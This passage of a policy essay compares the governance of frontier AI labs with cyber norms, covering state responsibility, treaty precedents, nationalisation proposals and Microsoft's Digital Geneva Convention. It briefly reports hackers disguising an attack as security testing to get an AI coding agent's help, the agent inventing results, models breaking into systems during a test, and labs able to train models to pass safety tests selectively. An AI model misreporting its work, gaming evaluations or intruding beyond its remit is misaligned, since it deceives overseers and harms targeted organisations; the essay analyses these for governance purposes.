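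That comparison weakens the argument somewhat. Britain was able to abolish a company that had an army, so a government can presumably deal with one that has data centres. But Britain acted only after a rebellion in India had shown what private rule could lead to, and Chesterman sees no similar appetite for confrontation now. On this evidence, governments have ample legal power, at least in the two countries where the labs are, but mainly lack the will to act and the knowledge to act well.

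Some government powers over frontier AI are weaker than they look. The export rule on model weights lasted four months. The Trump administration has since provided for officials to examine frontier models before release, but Chesterman notes that the scheme is voluntary and the tests are classified.

The mismatch therefore depends on what a government wants done. A government needs only authority over the lab to order a halt to a release, but it needs the lab's engineers to make a safeguard that works. Even if it seized the company, it would still have to persuade the engineers to stay.

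### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Frontier AI became a cybersecurity issue in its own right in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its new model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. Anthropic reported that the model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser without help. The company had not trained it specifically to do this, and according to a column in UN Today, the skill came with better reasoning.

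Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic let around 40 selected technology firms and other institutions use the model to secure their software, with credits towards the cost. No government had asked Anthropic to make the selection, and no public body had to approve it.

The NSA decided when Microsoft would learn of the dangerous flaw that EternalBlue exploited. Anthropic, a private company, later had a model that could find such flaws in bulk, and it decided which other companies could use the model first. Its choice favored defenders much more than the NSA's had. Releasing the model to everyone would also have helped attackers, and withholding it entirely would have left the flaws in place for someone else to find.

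The objection is about who chose the programme's participants. A hospital or power company outside it ran the same operating systems as those inside, but would benefit only once the software makers had issued fixes and its own staff had installed them. WannaCry showed how much damage can follow when organisations don't install fixes. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that frontier models already find flaws faster than organisations can repair them. If they are right, a private head start for software makers helps them issue fixes but doesn't help other organisations install them.

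Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence. A foreign company had decided who would get access, so governments without it had reason to worry about their national defence as well as their hospitals. According to the UN Today column, governments had begun to consider "soft nationalization", meaning more state control over the labs without state ownership. Some policymakers resisted because they feared what a state might do with a monopoly on such a tool.

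French president Emmanuel Macron publicly complained about Washington after the export order in June, warning that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Anthropic had made the decision in April and the US government made the one in June, but governments such as France's and Kenya's had no part in either.

The size of the advance Mythos Preview made is debatable. Labs benefit from sounding powerful, and Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that some of the labs' warnings about dangerous models serve to attract investors. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

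Until recently, writing a working exploit required scarce and expensive specialists, so a jump in this ability matters even if the model finds few flaws that other tools would miss. The seven-month lead is also fairly short, since on the earlier trend a model this good at exploitation would have arrived around November 2026 anyway. On 9 June, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). Before that, the organisations in Project Glasswing had exclusive access for about two months.

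### Cyber and frontier AI compared

The Mythos case was about keeping a tool from attackers, who had already used an earlier one. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers got Anthropic's coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive security testing. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. It also exaggerated and invented results, so the hackers had to check its output.

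A state-sponsored group chose the targets and used an American company's product for most of the work. This blurs the distinction between states doing harm in cyberspace and companies doing it with AI. The remaining difference is that a lab selling access to a model can watch for misuse and close the account, whereas no software maker could have shut down NotPetya. But the hackers can try another lab, and nobody can revoke their access to an open-weight model they have already downloaded.

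Britain's cyber agency and its AI Security Institute have both measured the extent of this help. The best model of early 2026 completed more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company network, at about £65 per attempt. By July, in a different 32-step simulation that the institute ran with its American counterpart, the strongest closed models finished the whole attack in six or seven attempts out of ten. The testers had switched off the models' outer safeguards to see the most the models could do, so an ordinary customer would probably have got less help.

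Wilkinson and colleagues are surely right that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. But a few governments can now test a frontier model closely, if they have skilled testers and the lab cooperates. Knowledge is more scattered in cyberspace. An intelligence agency knows its own exploits, while companies such as Microsoft often see an attack on their customers before any government does.

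An agreement on frontier AI would have to change what labs do, even if only governments signed it. Those governments would also have to keep their own hackers from misusing the models and avoid pressing labs to drop precautions for the sake of a national lead. The UN is an awkward place to negotiate such an agreement. *Silicon Sovereigns* describes international organisations as often "vehemently opposed" to private companies participating directly, and the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, in March 2024, only encouraged the private sector to obey the law.

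| Question | Cyber | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can cause the harm? | Mainly states for the largest attacks; also spyware vendors' customers and criminals | Labs, through what they build, test and release; also anyone who misuses a model, including state hackers |
| Who can stop it? | The government that orders the attack; software makers and network owners can limit the damage | The lab, until it publishes the weights; its host state, by order; chip and cloud suppliers, by cutting it off |
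| Who knows most about the capability? | Intelligence agencies and vendors about their own tools; companies about their products and networks | Labs; a few governments with skilled testers and access to the models |
| Who would have to restrain itself under an agreement? | States first, then the vendors and brokers that supply them | Labs first, then host states and any government that uses the models for attacks |
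| Who sits in the UN talks? | Governments decide; companies have a consultative role | Governments negotiate; companies may speak in the Global Dialogue, and the Scientific Panel's experts serve in a personal capacity |

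## The view that states should negotiate and make their companies comply

Most agreements on frontier AI would require the labs to change what they do, but the labs would not necessarily have to sign them. Governments have long made treaties about things that private firms own, such as satellites and chemical plants. Each state promises the others that the firms under its jurisdiction will follow the rules, then passes laws to make them comply. Supporters of this approach see no reason to treat AI differently.

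Supporters of this view rely largely on powers that only states have. A company can promise to test its models, but it cannot punish a competitor that refuses, and its next chief executive can drop the promise. A state can require every lab on its territory to do so, including labs founded later. If a lab breaks the rule, other governments know which state to complain to.

States also decide how much influence companies have in international bodies. Daugirdas (2026), in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, describes how accounting associations from ten countries set up a private board to write financial reporting standards. More than a hundred countries had adopted its standards by 2010, and as its influence grew, it drew more criticism for excluding everyone but business. It became partly public, under a monitoring board that states control. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism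 in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, followed AI talks in several international forums until mid-2025 and found that states still set the agenda, negotiated the commitments and carried them out, regardless of how many others took part.

Both works are convincing about who runs the negotiations, but they say less about who controls the labs. To show that governments already regulate AI, Daugirdas notes that the number of economies with at least one AI-related policy on intellectual property rose from 41 in 2017 to 140 in 2024. A copyright rule does not let a government stop a dangerous release, and most of those 140 economies have no frontier lab to regulate.

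### When a state answers for a company

Without a treaty, a state is not responsible for most of what its companies do. The standard statement of the law is the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, though the articles are not themselves a treaty. Under article 4, anything a state's own organs do counts as an act of the state, such as an intelligence agency breaking into a foreign network. But according to the Commission's commentary, private conduct is "not as such attributable to the State", even if the person or company has that state's nationality.

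Under article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of private parties that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. How much control this takes was a central issue in Nicaragua's case against the United States. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that financing and equipping the contras, a rebel force, did not make the United States responsible for everything they did. By the same reasoning, a Pentagon contract with a frontier lab would probably not make the United States responsible for every model the lab releases.

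A state can also break the law by failing to act. If a crowd storms an embassy, the host government is responsible for any failure to take the necessary measures to protect the building, though not for the crowd's actions. The same logic could apply to a host state that let a lab release a dangerous model. But the duty to protect embassies is old and clear. Governments have not agreed on a comparable duty to test frontier models, though a treaty could create one.

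### Satellites and chemical plants

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 goes well beyond the general law in making states responsible for private activities. The Soviet Union had wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to leave room for companies. As a compromise, Article VI lets companies operate in space but makes each state internationally responsible for its "national activities" there, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state.

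A satellite company therefore needs its government's permission before it launches, and the government must keep supervising it afterwards. Under Article VII, if a rocket or satellite damages another country or its citizens, the state that launched it, paid for the launch or provided the territory is liable, even if a private firm built and owned everything. This gives governments a financial reason to supervise their companies properly.

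The United States is therefore responsible for SpaceX's activities in orbit. This would not have helped Ukraine get Starlink coverage near Crimea, because being responsible for a company does not oblige a state to make it serve anyone. The treaty also lets each state decide what authorisation and supervision involve, and it creates no international inspectors.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is more demanding. Article VII requires each member state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids the state itself to do, and to make violations a crime. The state must also set up a national authority to deal with other members and with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention. To pass the obligation directly from governments to everyone else, a model law prepared for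 new members copies the treaty's ban on developing, producing or stockpiling chemical weapons almost word for word, but begins with "No person shall".

Britain's chemical weapons controls show how this works. Parliament passed the Chemical Weapons Act in 1996. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) describes how the national authority, a team in that department, collects information from about 350 companies, universities and other organisations each year. Anyone who wants to make, hold or use the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve agents, needs a licence. Eleven organisations received one in 2025, and only two of these could produce the chemicals. The authority sends declarations to the OPCW, whose inspectors check them by visiting some of the sites. They made five inspections in Britain in 2025,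 three at industrial plants, and in one case took samples for laboratory analysis. Ministers then report to Parliament.

Many other members have done much less. In March, the OPCW (2026) counted 131 of 193 member states with laws covering all the basic requirements. Another 36 had laws covering some of them, and 26 had either passed no law or not told the OPCW of one. These figures rely on governments' own reports. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) notes that some governments reported less complete laws than they had in earlier years, and the OPCW suspects this is partly because they keep poor records. Only nine of the 27 states with no known law at that point answered the OPCW's request for an update.

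These gaps would matter less for frontier AI, at least at first, because two countries host nearly all the leading labs. An agreement could achieve a lot with working national systems in those two countries. It would need such systems in more countries if labs or data centres began moving to places without rules.

A treaty that makes states responsible for their companies also needs a way to catch states that cheat. The worst failure of the Chemical Weapons Convention involved a state, not private firms. Syria joined the convention, declared a stockpile and let inspectors verify the destruction of what it had declared. The OPCW has since found that the declaration was neither accurate nor complete, and four of its investigation reports identify the Syrian armed forces as having used chemical weapons.

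The chemical precedent is also an easier case than AI in one respect, because nerve agents have very few peaceful uses and a chemical company loses almost nothing by agreeing not to make them. A frontier model is the main thing a lab has to sell. Any rule that delays its release costs the lab money and may help a competitor, so the lab has much more reason to resist the rule or look for a way around it.

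### A rule on testing before release

Suppose the United States and China agreed that no company may release a model that can attack an entire corporate network on its own until government testers have checked its safeguards. The rule would apply immediately to the strongest closed models, which can already usually do this in simulation. Both governments would then have to put the rule into effect.

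| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The governments agree on a threshold and a way to measure it | They leave it vague, or the technology makes it obsolete |
| Statute | Each legislature bans untested releases | One never passes the law |
| Licence | A regulator learns of large models early and can refuse a release | It lacks skilled staff, or ministers press it to approve a national champion |
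| Company | The lab reports its model and holds it back | It conceals the model or claims that it falls below the threshold |
| Test | Testers get enough access to find out what the model can do | They miss a dangerous ability |
| Report | Each government shows the other that it enforced the rule | It keeps the results secret, or the other side does not believe them |

Setting the threshold is difficult because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it has been trained. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that regulators therefore treat a large amount of training computation, commonly 10²⁶ operations, as a warning sign. A company planning to exceed that figure would notify the government. In time it might also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the training run is acceptably safe, of the kind nuclear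 plants already need. The trained model would be tested before release.

Belfield expects the computing threshold to rise so that it covers only a few of the largest models. But Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that better data and algorithms keep improving models even when computing power is capped. A model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations may therefore soon do what only a larger one can do now. The threshold would have to fall to keep covering models with the same abilities, and the rule would then apply to many more companies. The treaty would need a procedure for changing the figure without a new round of ratification.

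The United States does not yet have the licensing step. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the June 2026 executive order as rejecting a licensing regime in favour of voluntary access for officials up to 30 days before release. To carry out the imagined treaty, Washington would have to pass a new law or stretch an existing one, as it did with export controls that month.

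The statute would also have to deal with companies that operate in several countries. The chemical weapons treaty requires states to apply their criminal law to their citizens' conduct abroad, but not to their companies' conduct. An AI treaty with the same wording could let a lab release a model through a subsidiary in a state that had not joined. Even a perfect ban on release would not cover what a lab does with a model internally. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into another company's systems during a test, before any release.

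The lab can influence the test results. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet the conditions for relaxing an AI agreement, whatever the purpose of those conditions. Labs would have the same incentive to pass these tests. A lab could train its model to refuse the specific requests testers use while leaving similar ones unguarded. Testers could reduce this risk by keeping some tests secret and trying to get around the safeguards themselves, though Belfield notes that they may need access to the weights to do this properly.

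Secrecy creates a problem at the last step because the American scheme relies on classified tests. Classification may be sensible when the results describe how to attack computer networks, but neither Beijing nor Washington could check the other's classified results. Belfield suggests that governments could share redacted results with rivals. If one side still suspected the other of cheating, it might have few good options. Finke makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that neither side could shut down the other's AI development, so the main penalty for a violation would be damage to the violator's reputation.

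By contrast, a government complies with the UN norm against attacking another state's computer emergency response teams by telling its military and intelligence agencies to leave those teams alone, and the agencies obey. Compliance requires no licence, company cooperation or product test. If an agency disobeys, its conduct still counts as the state's own under article 4. Compliance takes more steps only when the government uses outsiders, such as i-Soon in China or the companies that the United States now plans to license to act against criminal groups.

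The AI rule thus adds several links, most of them between the government and the lab, so more people have to do their jobs for it to work. But a rule about release is easier to police than most cyber norms, because labs release commercial models in public. If an American company put an untested model on sale, Chinese officials could find out the same day. With cyber norms, other countries cannot see whether a minister gave the order, and an attacker can hide its identity.

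### Whether a state can monitor what it signs

The strongest objection to leaving everything to governments is that even a state acting in good faith may sign a promise it has no means of keeping. Belfield observes that until recently, governments learned of new frontier models when companies announced them or chose to notify officials beforehand. A minister who relied on public announcements could wrongly assure another country that no lab was training a forbidden model.

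Belfield recommends monitoring the chips. Large data centres would send auditors anonymised reports of how much computing they were doing. In one proposal, an auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the company's research stays private. Inspectors could then visit to check that nobody had tampered with the chips.

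Making companies comply looks feasible because so few of them supply the hardware. Belfield counts between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. Cloud companies can also report what they see to governments. According to the Cairo Review, press reports suggest that Amazon's cloud division alerted American officials to a possible way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The arrangement is awkward because Amazon rents chips to Anthropic and also develops its own models, but it gave the government information it might otherwise have lacked.

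Chip monitoring can show that a large training run took place, but not what the finished model can do. It would be most useful for finding models that a lab had not declared, and the regulator would still depend on testing to assess declared ones.

Some people argue that states have little choice but to take responsibility, because their rivals already treat private labs as part of the state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes research that found Chinese military experts consistently connected AlphaGo, the Go-playing system built by the Google-owned lab DeepMind, with American state power. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts now draw the same conclusion from Anthropic's engineers working inside the NSA. Many American analysts regard Chinese labs as effectively nationalised, although the Cairo Review finds no evidence that those labs are deeply involved in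 China's military industry.

If Beijing will blame Washington for whatever an American lab does, Washington gains little by insisting that the lab is independent. It therefore has good reason to supervise the lab, but being blamed for a company does not give a government control over it. Blame and lack of control make each other worse. If a lab secretly breaks the testing rule and American regulators fail to notice, Chinese officials who regard the lab as an arm of the state will probably conclude that Washington cheated, and they may drop the rule themselves. A government in this position needs to know what its labs are doing and have evidence that a suspicious rival would accept.

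### Taking closer control of the labs

Some people see this as a reason for governments to go beyond regulation. A state that runs frontier AI development, or at least has its own staff working on it, would no longer have to rely on what companies choose to report. Proposals range from full nationalisation to a partnership between companies and several governments.

#### Full nationalisation

Under full nationalisation, the government would take over the labs and decide what they train and release. This would remove most of the steps between a treaty and the people who have to carry it out, much as in the cyber case. A minister could order a model withheld without going to court against its owner. The state could also protect the model weights better. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, have defined five levels of protection, the highest two meant to stop capable states. Belfield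 reported that in 2024 no company met even the third, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

The legal effect would depend on how the government took over the lab. If the lab became a government department, all its conduct would count as the state's. If it remained a separate company owned by the state, ownership alone would generally not make its conduct the state's, so the treaty would have to say that the state is responsible for what the company does.

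Belfield thinks the US is very unlikely to nationalise its AI companies. Buying them at the market price would cost trillions of dollars, and taking them for less would provoke fierce legal and political opposition. The US government has also had little experience of large state-run projects for decades. The Cairo Review similarly expects Washington to consider outright seizure only after lesser measures have failed or a crisis has struck. It lists possible triggers, including a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major training run that officials discover too late, and a Chinese breakthrough.

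China could take over a lab more easily but has less need to, because its government already influences companies through licences, security reviews, public contracts and the allocation of computing power. The Cairo Review describes these tools as an "exoskeleton" around the industry and says Beijing would probably not give up the benefits of private competition unless a firm became both indispensable and unmanageable.

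#### Contracts and security rules

The Cairo Review expects partial state control of AI labs, or soft nationalisation, to develop in stages in the United States. Labs would first report on their models and data centres, and officials would examine them. The government would then gain a say over risky releases and over who may use certain abilities. Later, labs would develop some models in classified facilities and depend on defence contracts, and the government could claim priority on their computing power in an emergency. The result would resemble the arms industry, where private firms build weapons under close state supervision.

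This approach is much cheaper than buying the companies, and parts of it already exist. The government can also adjust its control as the danger becomes clearer. But the rules can develop through a series of disputes, without a law that establishes who decides. In the argument over Fable 5, the lab, its cloud provider, intelligence agencies and the White House seem to have worked out a procedure as they went along. Foreign governments would struggle to rely on a promise that depended on such arrangements. They might also turn to Chinese open-weight models, which Washington cannot withdraw. An agreement that covered only closed models would then govern less of the technology.

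Government contracts with labs create a further difficulty for a treaty. A government that depends on a lab for its own cyber operations has a reason to regulate it leniently, and its officials might have to hold back a model that the military wants to use. Britain's chemical authority faces no comparable temptation, since the government does not want nerve agents from the firms it licenses. Any serious version of partial control would need testers who do not answer to the model's military customers.

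#### Belfield's allied partnership

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a joint project between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies. The partners might include Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Britain, along with firms such as Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. They would pool money and chips to build a very large computing cluster, probably in the United States, and train frontier models there under the protection of American security agencies.

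Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and several allies that share the costs. Allies that pay more get earlier access and more of the technology. Belfield acknowledges that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

The project would begin with a pilot training run. If that went well, the partners would build larger clusters and gradually bring in the remaining private and national projects, perhaps by giving the partnership first claim on the best chips. The partnership would seek agreements with adversaries only after that, using its own records of training runs and tests as evidence.

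Belfield ranks this partnership against a purely private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. The partnership comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an adversarial race and resistance to misuse. The national project comes first on security, and the private project comes first on feasibility, where the partnership comes last. These rankings are Belfield's judgement, offered as a contribution to a debate, and the overall result depends on how much weight one gives to feasibility.

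Part of the argument is also out of date. Belfield wrote in September 2024, when a frontier training run cost tens of millions of dollars. He expected later clusters to cost so much that a company would be risking its future on one, so sharing the cost with governments looked like a major attraction. The largest American technology companies are now paying for huge clusters themselves, so they evidently do not need the allies' money yet. The better reason to include allies is that companies in the Netherlands and Taiwan make essential chipmaking machines and chips.

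#### Talent, state power and the race

All three forms of control could drive away the researchers who make a lab valuable. Staff with access to secret work may need citizenship or intrusive background checks, and may have to work in windowless rooms without their phones. The Cairo Review warns that a nationalised Chinese lab could lose its best people and fall behind despite privileged access to state computers. Belfield replies that companies in a partnership could still make a profit, which matters to employees who hold shares, and that a government could impose strict security on all labs at once so that none lost staff to a laxer competitor. That should reduce losses within one country, but it would do less to keep foreign researchers, whom a citizenship rule would exclude regardless of pay.

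Closer control would also give a government a great deal of power over its own citizens. Belfield warns that leaders could use a national project to undermine democracy, and recalls that the United States hid the funding of the Manhattan Project, its first atomic bomb program, from Congress and even the vice president. Defenders of state control can answer that elected governments are at least accountable to voters, unlike a lab's owners. Belfield adds that such a secret would be harder to keep if several governments and companies shared it, and recommends oversight by Congress and the courts and protection for whistleblowers.

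Allies are a weaker safeguard than they seem. In Belfield's plan, the US government would make the final decisions, while its partners could object or leave. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China, so leaving would be a serious step. If the partnership had by then absorbed the other Western projects, they would also have no other source of a comparable model.

The third danger is a faster and more hostile race. The main fear in the Cairo Review is that Washington and Beijing will each take the other's growing control over its labs as proof of military intent. Patell and Guest explain why reassurance would be hard. A government's promise of restraint may mean little once powerful AI has put it far ahead of everyone else, because it would then gain much more from breaking the promise and may have different leaders. They are discussing the most extreme case,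 and they argue that modest reassurance could still help while a rival is uncertain about what AI can do.

Belfield argues that an allied project would reduce the pressure to race, since its members would have a clear lead and could take time over safety. But the American lead over China is about seven months, according to the estimate Finke uses, which leaves little room for lengthy precautions. Belfield also thinks that Beijing would worry less about a surprise attack from a project with many partners, because the United States would find it hard to get them all to agree to one in secret. That may be true, but a project that excludes China by design and gathers the West's chips would still look like an attempt to win the race.

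The timing of negotiations with China therefore matters a great deal. Belfield would wait until the partnership has brought in its competitors. The Cairo Review proposes starting now, while the labs are still private, and keeping to narrow subjects such as notice before the release of models with dangerous cyber or biological abilities, the security of weights, and a channel for reporting incidents. Starting early looks safer because China would have a say before the West combined its labs, and both governments could find out whether their existing powers over companies were enough to meet a limited commitment.

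## The view that companies belong in the negotiation

Governments that negotiate over frontier AI need the labs to explain what the models can do and to carry out any agreement. Some people conclude that the labs should take part in the talks. The more cautious want governments to consult companies, while others want companies to sign agreements alongside states. Much of the argument comes from cybersecurity, where Microsoft was its best-known advocate.

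### Microsoft's Digital Geneva Convention

For some years, Microsoft had wanted states to limit their cyber operations. In *International Cybersecurity Norms*, McKay, Neutze and colleagues (2014) proposed six norms on the company's behalf and urged states with offensive capabilities to commit to such norms politically first and make them law later.

Brad Smith called for a treaty at a security conference in San Francisco on 14 February 2017. He wanted governments to protect civilians online in peacetime, as they had agreed in 1949 to protect civilians in wartime. *The Need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (Smith, 2017) argues that the private sector owns and runs cyberspace, from undersea cables to phones, so a government that attacks someone there is attacking private property. It adds that companies, rather than other governments, are the first to respond to these attacks.

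The plan had three parts. Governments would promise not to attack the private sector or civilian infrastructure. An independent organisation, which Smith compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would investigate attacks and name the governments behind them. Technology companies would pledge to protect customers everywhere and not to help anyone attack them, and so become a "trusted and neutral Digital Switzerland".

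Microsoft's request was unusual for a company. According to CircleID (2017), an internet policy site, an internet company inviting governments to adopt a convention would have been unthinkable two years earlier. Hurel and Lobato explain in *Unpacking Cyber Norms* that companies acting as norm entrepreneurs usually promote standards among other companies. Microsoft was trying to change how states behave and to gain acceptance as a participant in diplomacy.

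In April 2017 Microsoft set out the details in three short papers. *A Digital Geneva Convention to protect cyberspace* listed ten commitments for states, and *A Tech Accord to protect people in cyberspace* listed six for industry. Many of the commitments in the two lists match.

| Subject | What states would promise | What companies would promise |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Not to attack critical infrastructure, the financial system or cloud services; to avoid mass damage to civilian facilities | Not to help any government attack customers anywhere |
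| Software flaws | To have a clear policy that strongly favours reporting flaws to their makers | To fix flaws for all users at the same time and coordinate how they handle them |
| Backdoors | Not to insert or require them in mass-market products | Not to help any government undermine such products |
| Cyber weapons | To keep them limited, precise, secure and not reusable, and to stop their spread | Not to trade in flaws for offensive purposes |
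| Response to attacks | To help companies detect attacks and recover | To help governments and one another do the same |
| Elections and trade secrets | Not to hack journalists or private citizens involved in elections, or steal secrets to help other companies | No matching promise |

Microsoft had already softened its main request. In *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017), a post that accompanied the speech, it asked governments to report flaws "rather than stockpile, sell or exploit them". The April wording would have let an agency keep some flaws unreported. The NSA, which already disclosed most of the flaws it found, could have argued that it complied even while using EternalBlue. Neither version would have banned ordinary espionage.

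Most of the industry promises would have required little change from Microsoft, since by its own account it already did no offensive work. The promise to provide patches was harder to keep. Around the time Smith told the conference that companies should provide patches to all customers everywhere, Microsoft finished a Windows XP patch, which it provided only to paying customers until WannaCry struck.

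The third paper, Microsoft's *An attribution organization to strengthen trust online*, proposed giving governments less power than Smith had in February. He had wanted experts from governments, companies and universities to run the investigating body together. By April, Microsoft wanted it to be non-governmental and led by the private sector. Government experts could help, but no government could veto a final report. The body would investigate only the most serious attacks, submit its findings to peer review and leave any punishment to states.

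Microsoft had a good reason for giving companies this role, since the evidence of an attack is usually spread among technology firms, telecoms operators and victims. But the comparison with the IAEA overstated the powers such a body would have had. States created the IAEA by treaty and have agreed to let its inspectors into their nuclear sites. A body of private experts would have had no right to examine the suspected attacker's computers, so it would have worked mainly from evidence on the victims' side.

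### Why no state took it up

No government proposed the convention as a draft treaty. Only a state can submit a text for negotiation at the UN, and Microsoft's proposal suited none of the main powers. Western governments had resisted Russia's requests for a cyber treaty for almost twenty years and maintained that existing law was enough. Russia and China were more open to a treaty, but were unlikely to accept one under which mostly Western companies would publicly accuse them. None of these governments wanted to give up offensive operations. Four months after Smith's speech, the UN experts failed to agree even on how existing law applies.

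Smith overestimated the support for the convention. In April 2017 the G7 group of rich democracies issued a declaration on state behaviour in cyberspace, which Smith (2017) called an encouraging step towards the convention, although the declaration's norms were voluntary. By December Microsoft's *Digital Geneva Convention* blog series was presenting norms as a way to make progress towards a treaty.

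A treaty would also have left its most responsible members exposed if others had stayed out. *Microsoft Wants a Digital Geneva Convention*, a comment from the Michigan Journal of International Law, raises this problem. It describes the Digital Switzerland as the part of the proposal most likely to succeed, because companies can adopt standards faster than states can.

The name did not help the proposal much either. The Fourth Geneva Convention mostly protects civilians in enemy hands, such as people under occupation. Governments wrote the general ban on attacking civilians into a 1977 protocol that the United States has never ratified. These rules also apply in wartime, while Smith was concerned with peacetime, when the UN Charter already limits the use of force. A treaty that listed forbidden peacetime targets might have suggested that governments could attack the rest.

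The analogy with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was weaker still. Smith wanted companies to come together "as the ICRC did in 1949" and sign their own pledge in conjunction with states. In November he compared technology companies to the medics and volunteers who help anyone injured anywhere, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft's Smith Adds Cyber Red Cross To His Digital Geneva Convention Call* (2017). But the ICRC is a humanitarian body that sells nothing to either side. It usually raises abuses with governments in confidence, which helps it keep access to prisoners, whereas Microsoft wanted an organisation that would name attackers in public. The ICRC's role in 1949 is also a poor precedent for companies that want to sign treaties, because it prepared drafts and advised the conference as an expert, and then states negotiated and signed the conventions.

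### Parity and neutrality

In *Digital Switzerlands* (2019), the American law professor Kristen Eichensehr examines two claims implied by the Swiss comparison, that technology companies are on a par with states and that they are neutral between them.

The case for treating companies as equals of states starts with their size. Facebook had 1.47 billion daily users in 2018, more than the population of China, and a 2016 ranking of governments and corporations by revenue put Apple ahead of Switzerland. Companies had also begun to do governments' work. In 2014 a group that included Microsoft and Cisco exposed hackers it linked to Chinese intelligence and removed more than 43,000 copies of their tools from infected machines, without involving the police. Denmark appointed an ambassador to the technology industry in 2017.

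But companies have no territory, states do not recognise them as equals, and they must obey the law wherever they have staff or property. Eichensehr notes that a company may have to choose between obeying a law it dislikes and leaving the country, a choice Switzerland does not face.

Frontier labs can build something that most governments cannot, which gives them a better claim to parity with states than the large user bases of the companies Eichensehr studied. But the labs' independence is more fragile. When the US export order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models, customers in every country lost them. An American lab would struggle to escape such an order by moving abroad, because its staff and much of its computing power are in the United States, and Washington also controls exports of the chips it would need elsewhere. If a lab signed an international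 agreement promising foreign hospitals access to a defensive model, it could keep the promise only while its host state allowed it to.

In Eichensehr's account, neutrality means that a company does for its own government only what it would do for any other. Scott Charney, then a Microsoft vice president, said that when one country attacks another, Microsoft sees one customer attacking another. Neutrality suits companies that earn much of their money abroad, such as Apple, which made 63 percent of its sales there in 2017. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when it refused to write software that would let the FBI into a locked iPhone. It said that other governments would also demand the tool once it existed.

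Even Microsoft, the original "Digital Switzerland," had trouble meeting this standard. In 2018 it said it would sell AI and other advanced technology to the Pentagon, but Smith would not say whether it would provide all the same products to the Chinese military.

The American labs are far from treating all governments alike. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and none of them offers comparable work to Beijing. Anthropic, which has had engineers working inside the NSA, stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership in September 2025. A lab may still refuse its host state some uses of a model, as Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon shows.

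AI labs probably should not try to be neutral. Eichensehr warns that neutrality can turn into complicity, as when Switzerland's business with German banks in the Second World War helped Germany pay for essential goods. A lab that sold the same hacking model to every government would be neutral, but it would make everyone less safe. If labs cannot be neutral, they cannot enter a negotiation as the impartial helpers Smith describes. Chinese officials would probably treat OpenAI or Anthropic as part of the American delegation, and American officials would probably treat a Chinese lab as part of China's.

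### The Paris Call

The Paris Call of November 2018 set out voluntary principles open to both states and companies, and it came closer than any UN document to treating the two as equals. An official in Macron's office, quoted by Fortune (2018), described the internet as a space that private players managed but nobody governed.

The Paris Call (2021) has nine principles. Supporters agree to protect people and infrastructure, the internet itself, elections and intellectual property. They also agree to stop malicious tools from spreading, keep products secure throughout their lives, promote basic security habits, prevent private companies from hacking back, and strengthen international norms. Several of these principles cover things that companies do themselves, which the UN norms of 2015 do not.

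More than 50 states signed at the launch, along with 90 non-profit organisations and universities and 130 companies and business groups, according to the Council of Europe's *Paris Call on cyberspace*. EM360Tech, a technology news site, lists Microsoft, Facebook, Google, IBM and HP among the companies. Every EU member state signed, as did Britain, Canada and New Zealand, but the United States and Australia did not. A year later, Microsoft's *Paris Call* (2019) put state support at almost 40 percent of UN members.

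The United States and the EU as an institution joined the Paris Call in November 2021. Price (2021) announced the US decision for the State Department in *The United States Supports the Paris Call for Trust and Security* and presented it as part of a renewed engagement with other countries. China and Russia have never joined, so the Call's commitments do not apply to Russia, whose government American prosecutors blame for NotPetya.

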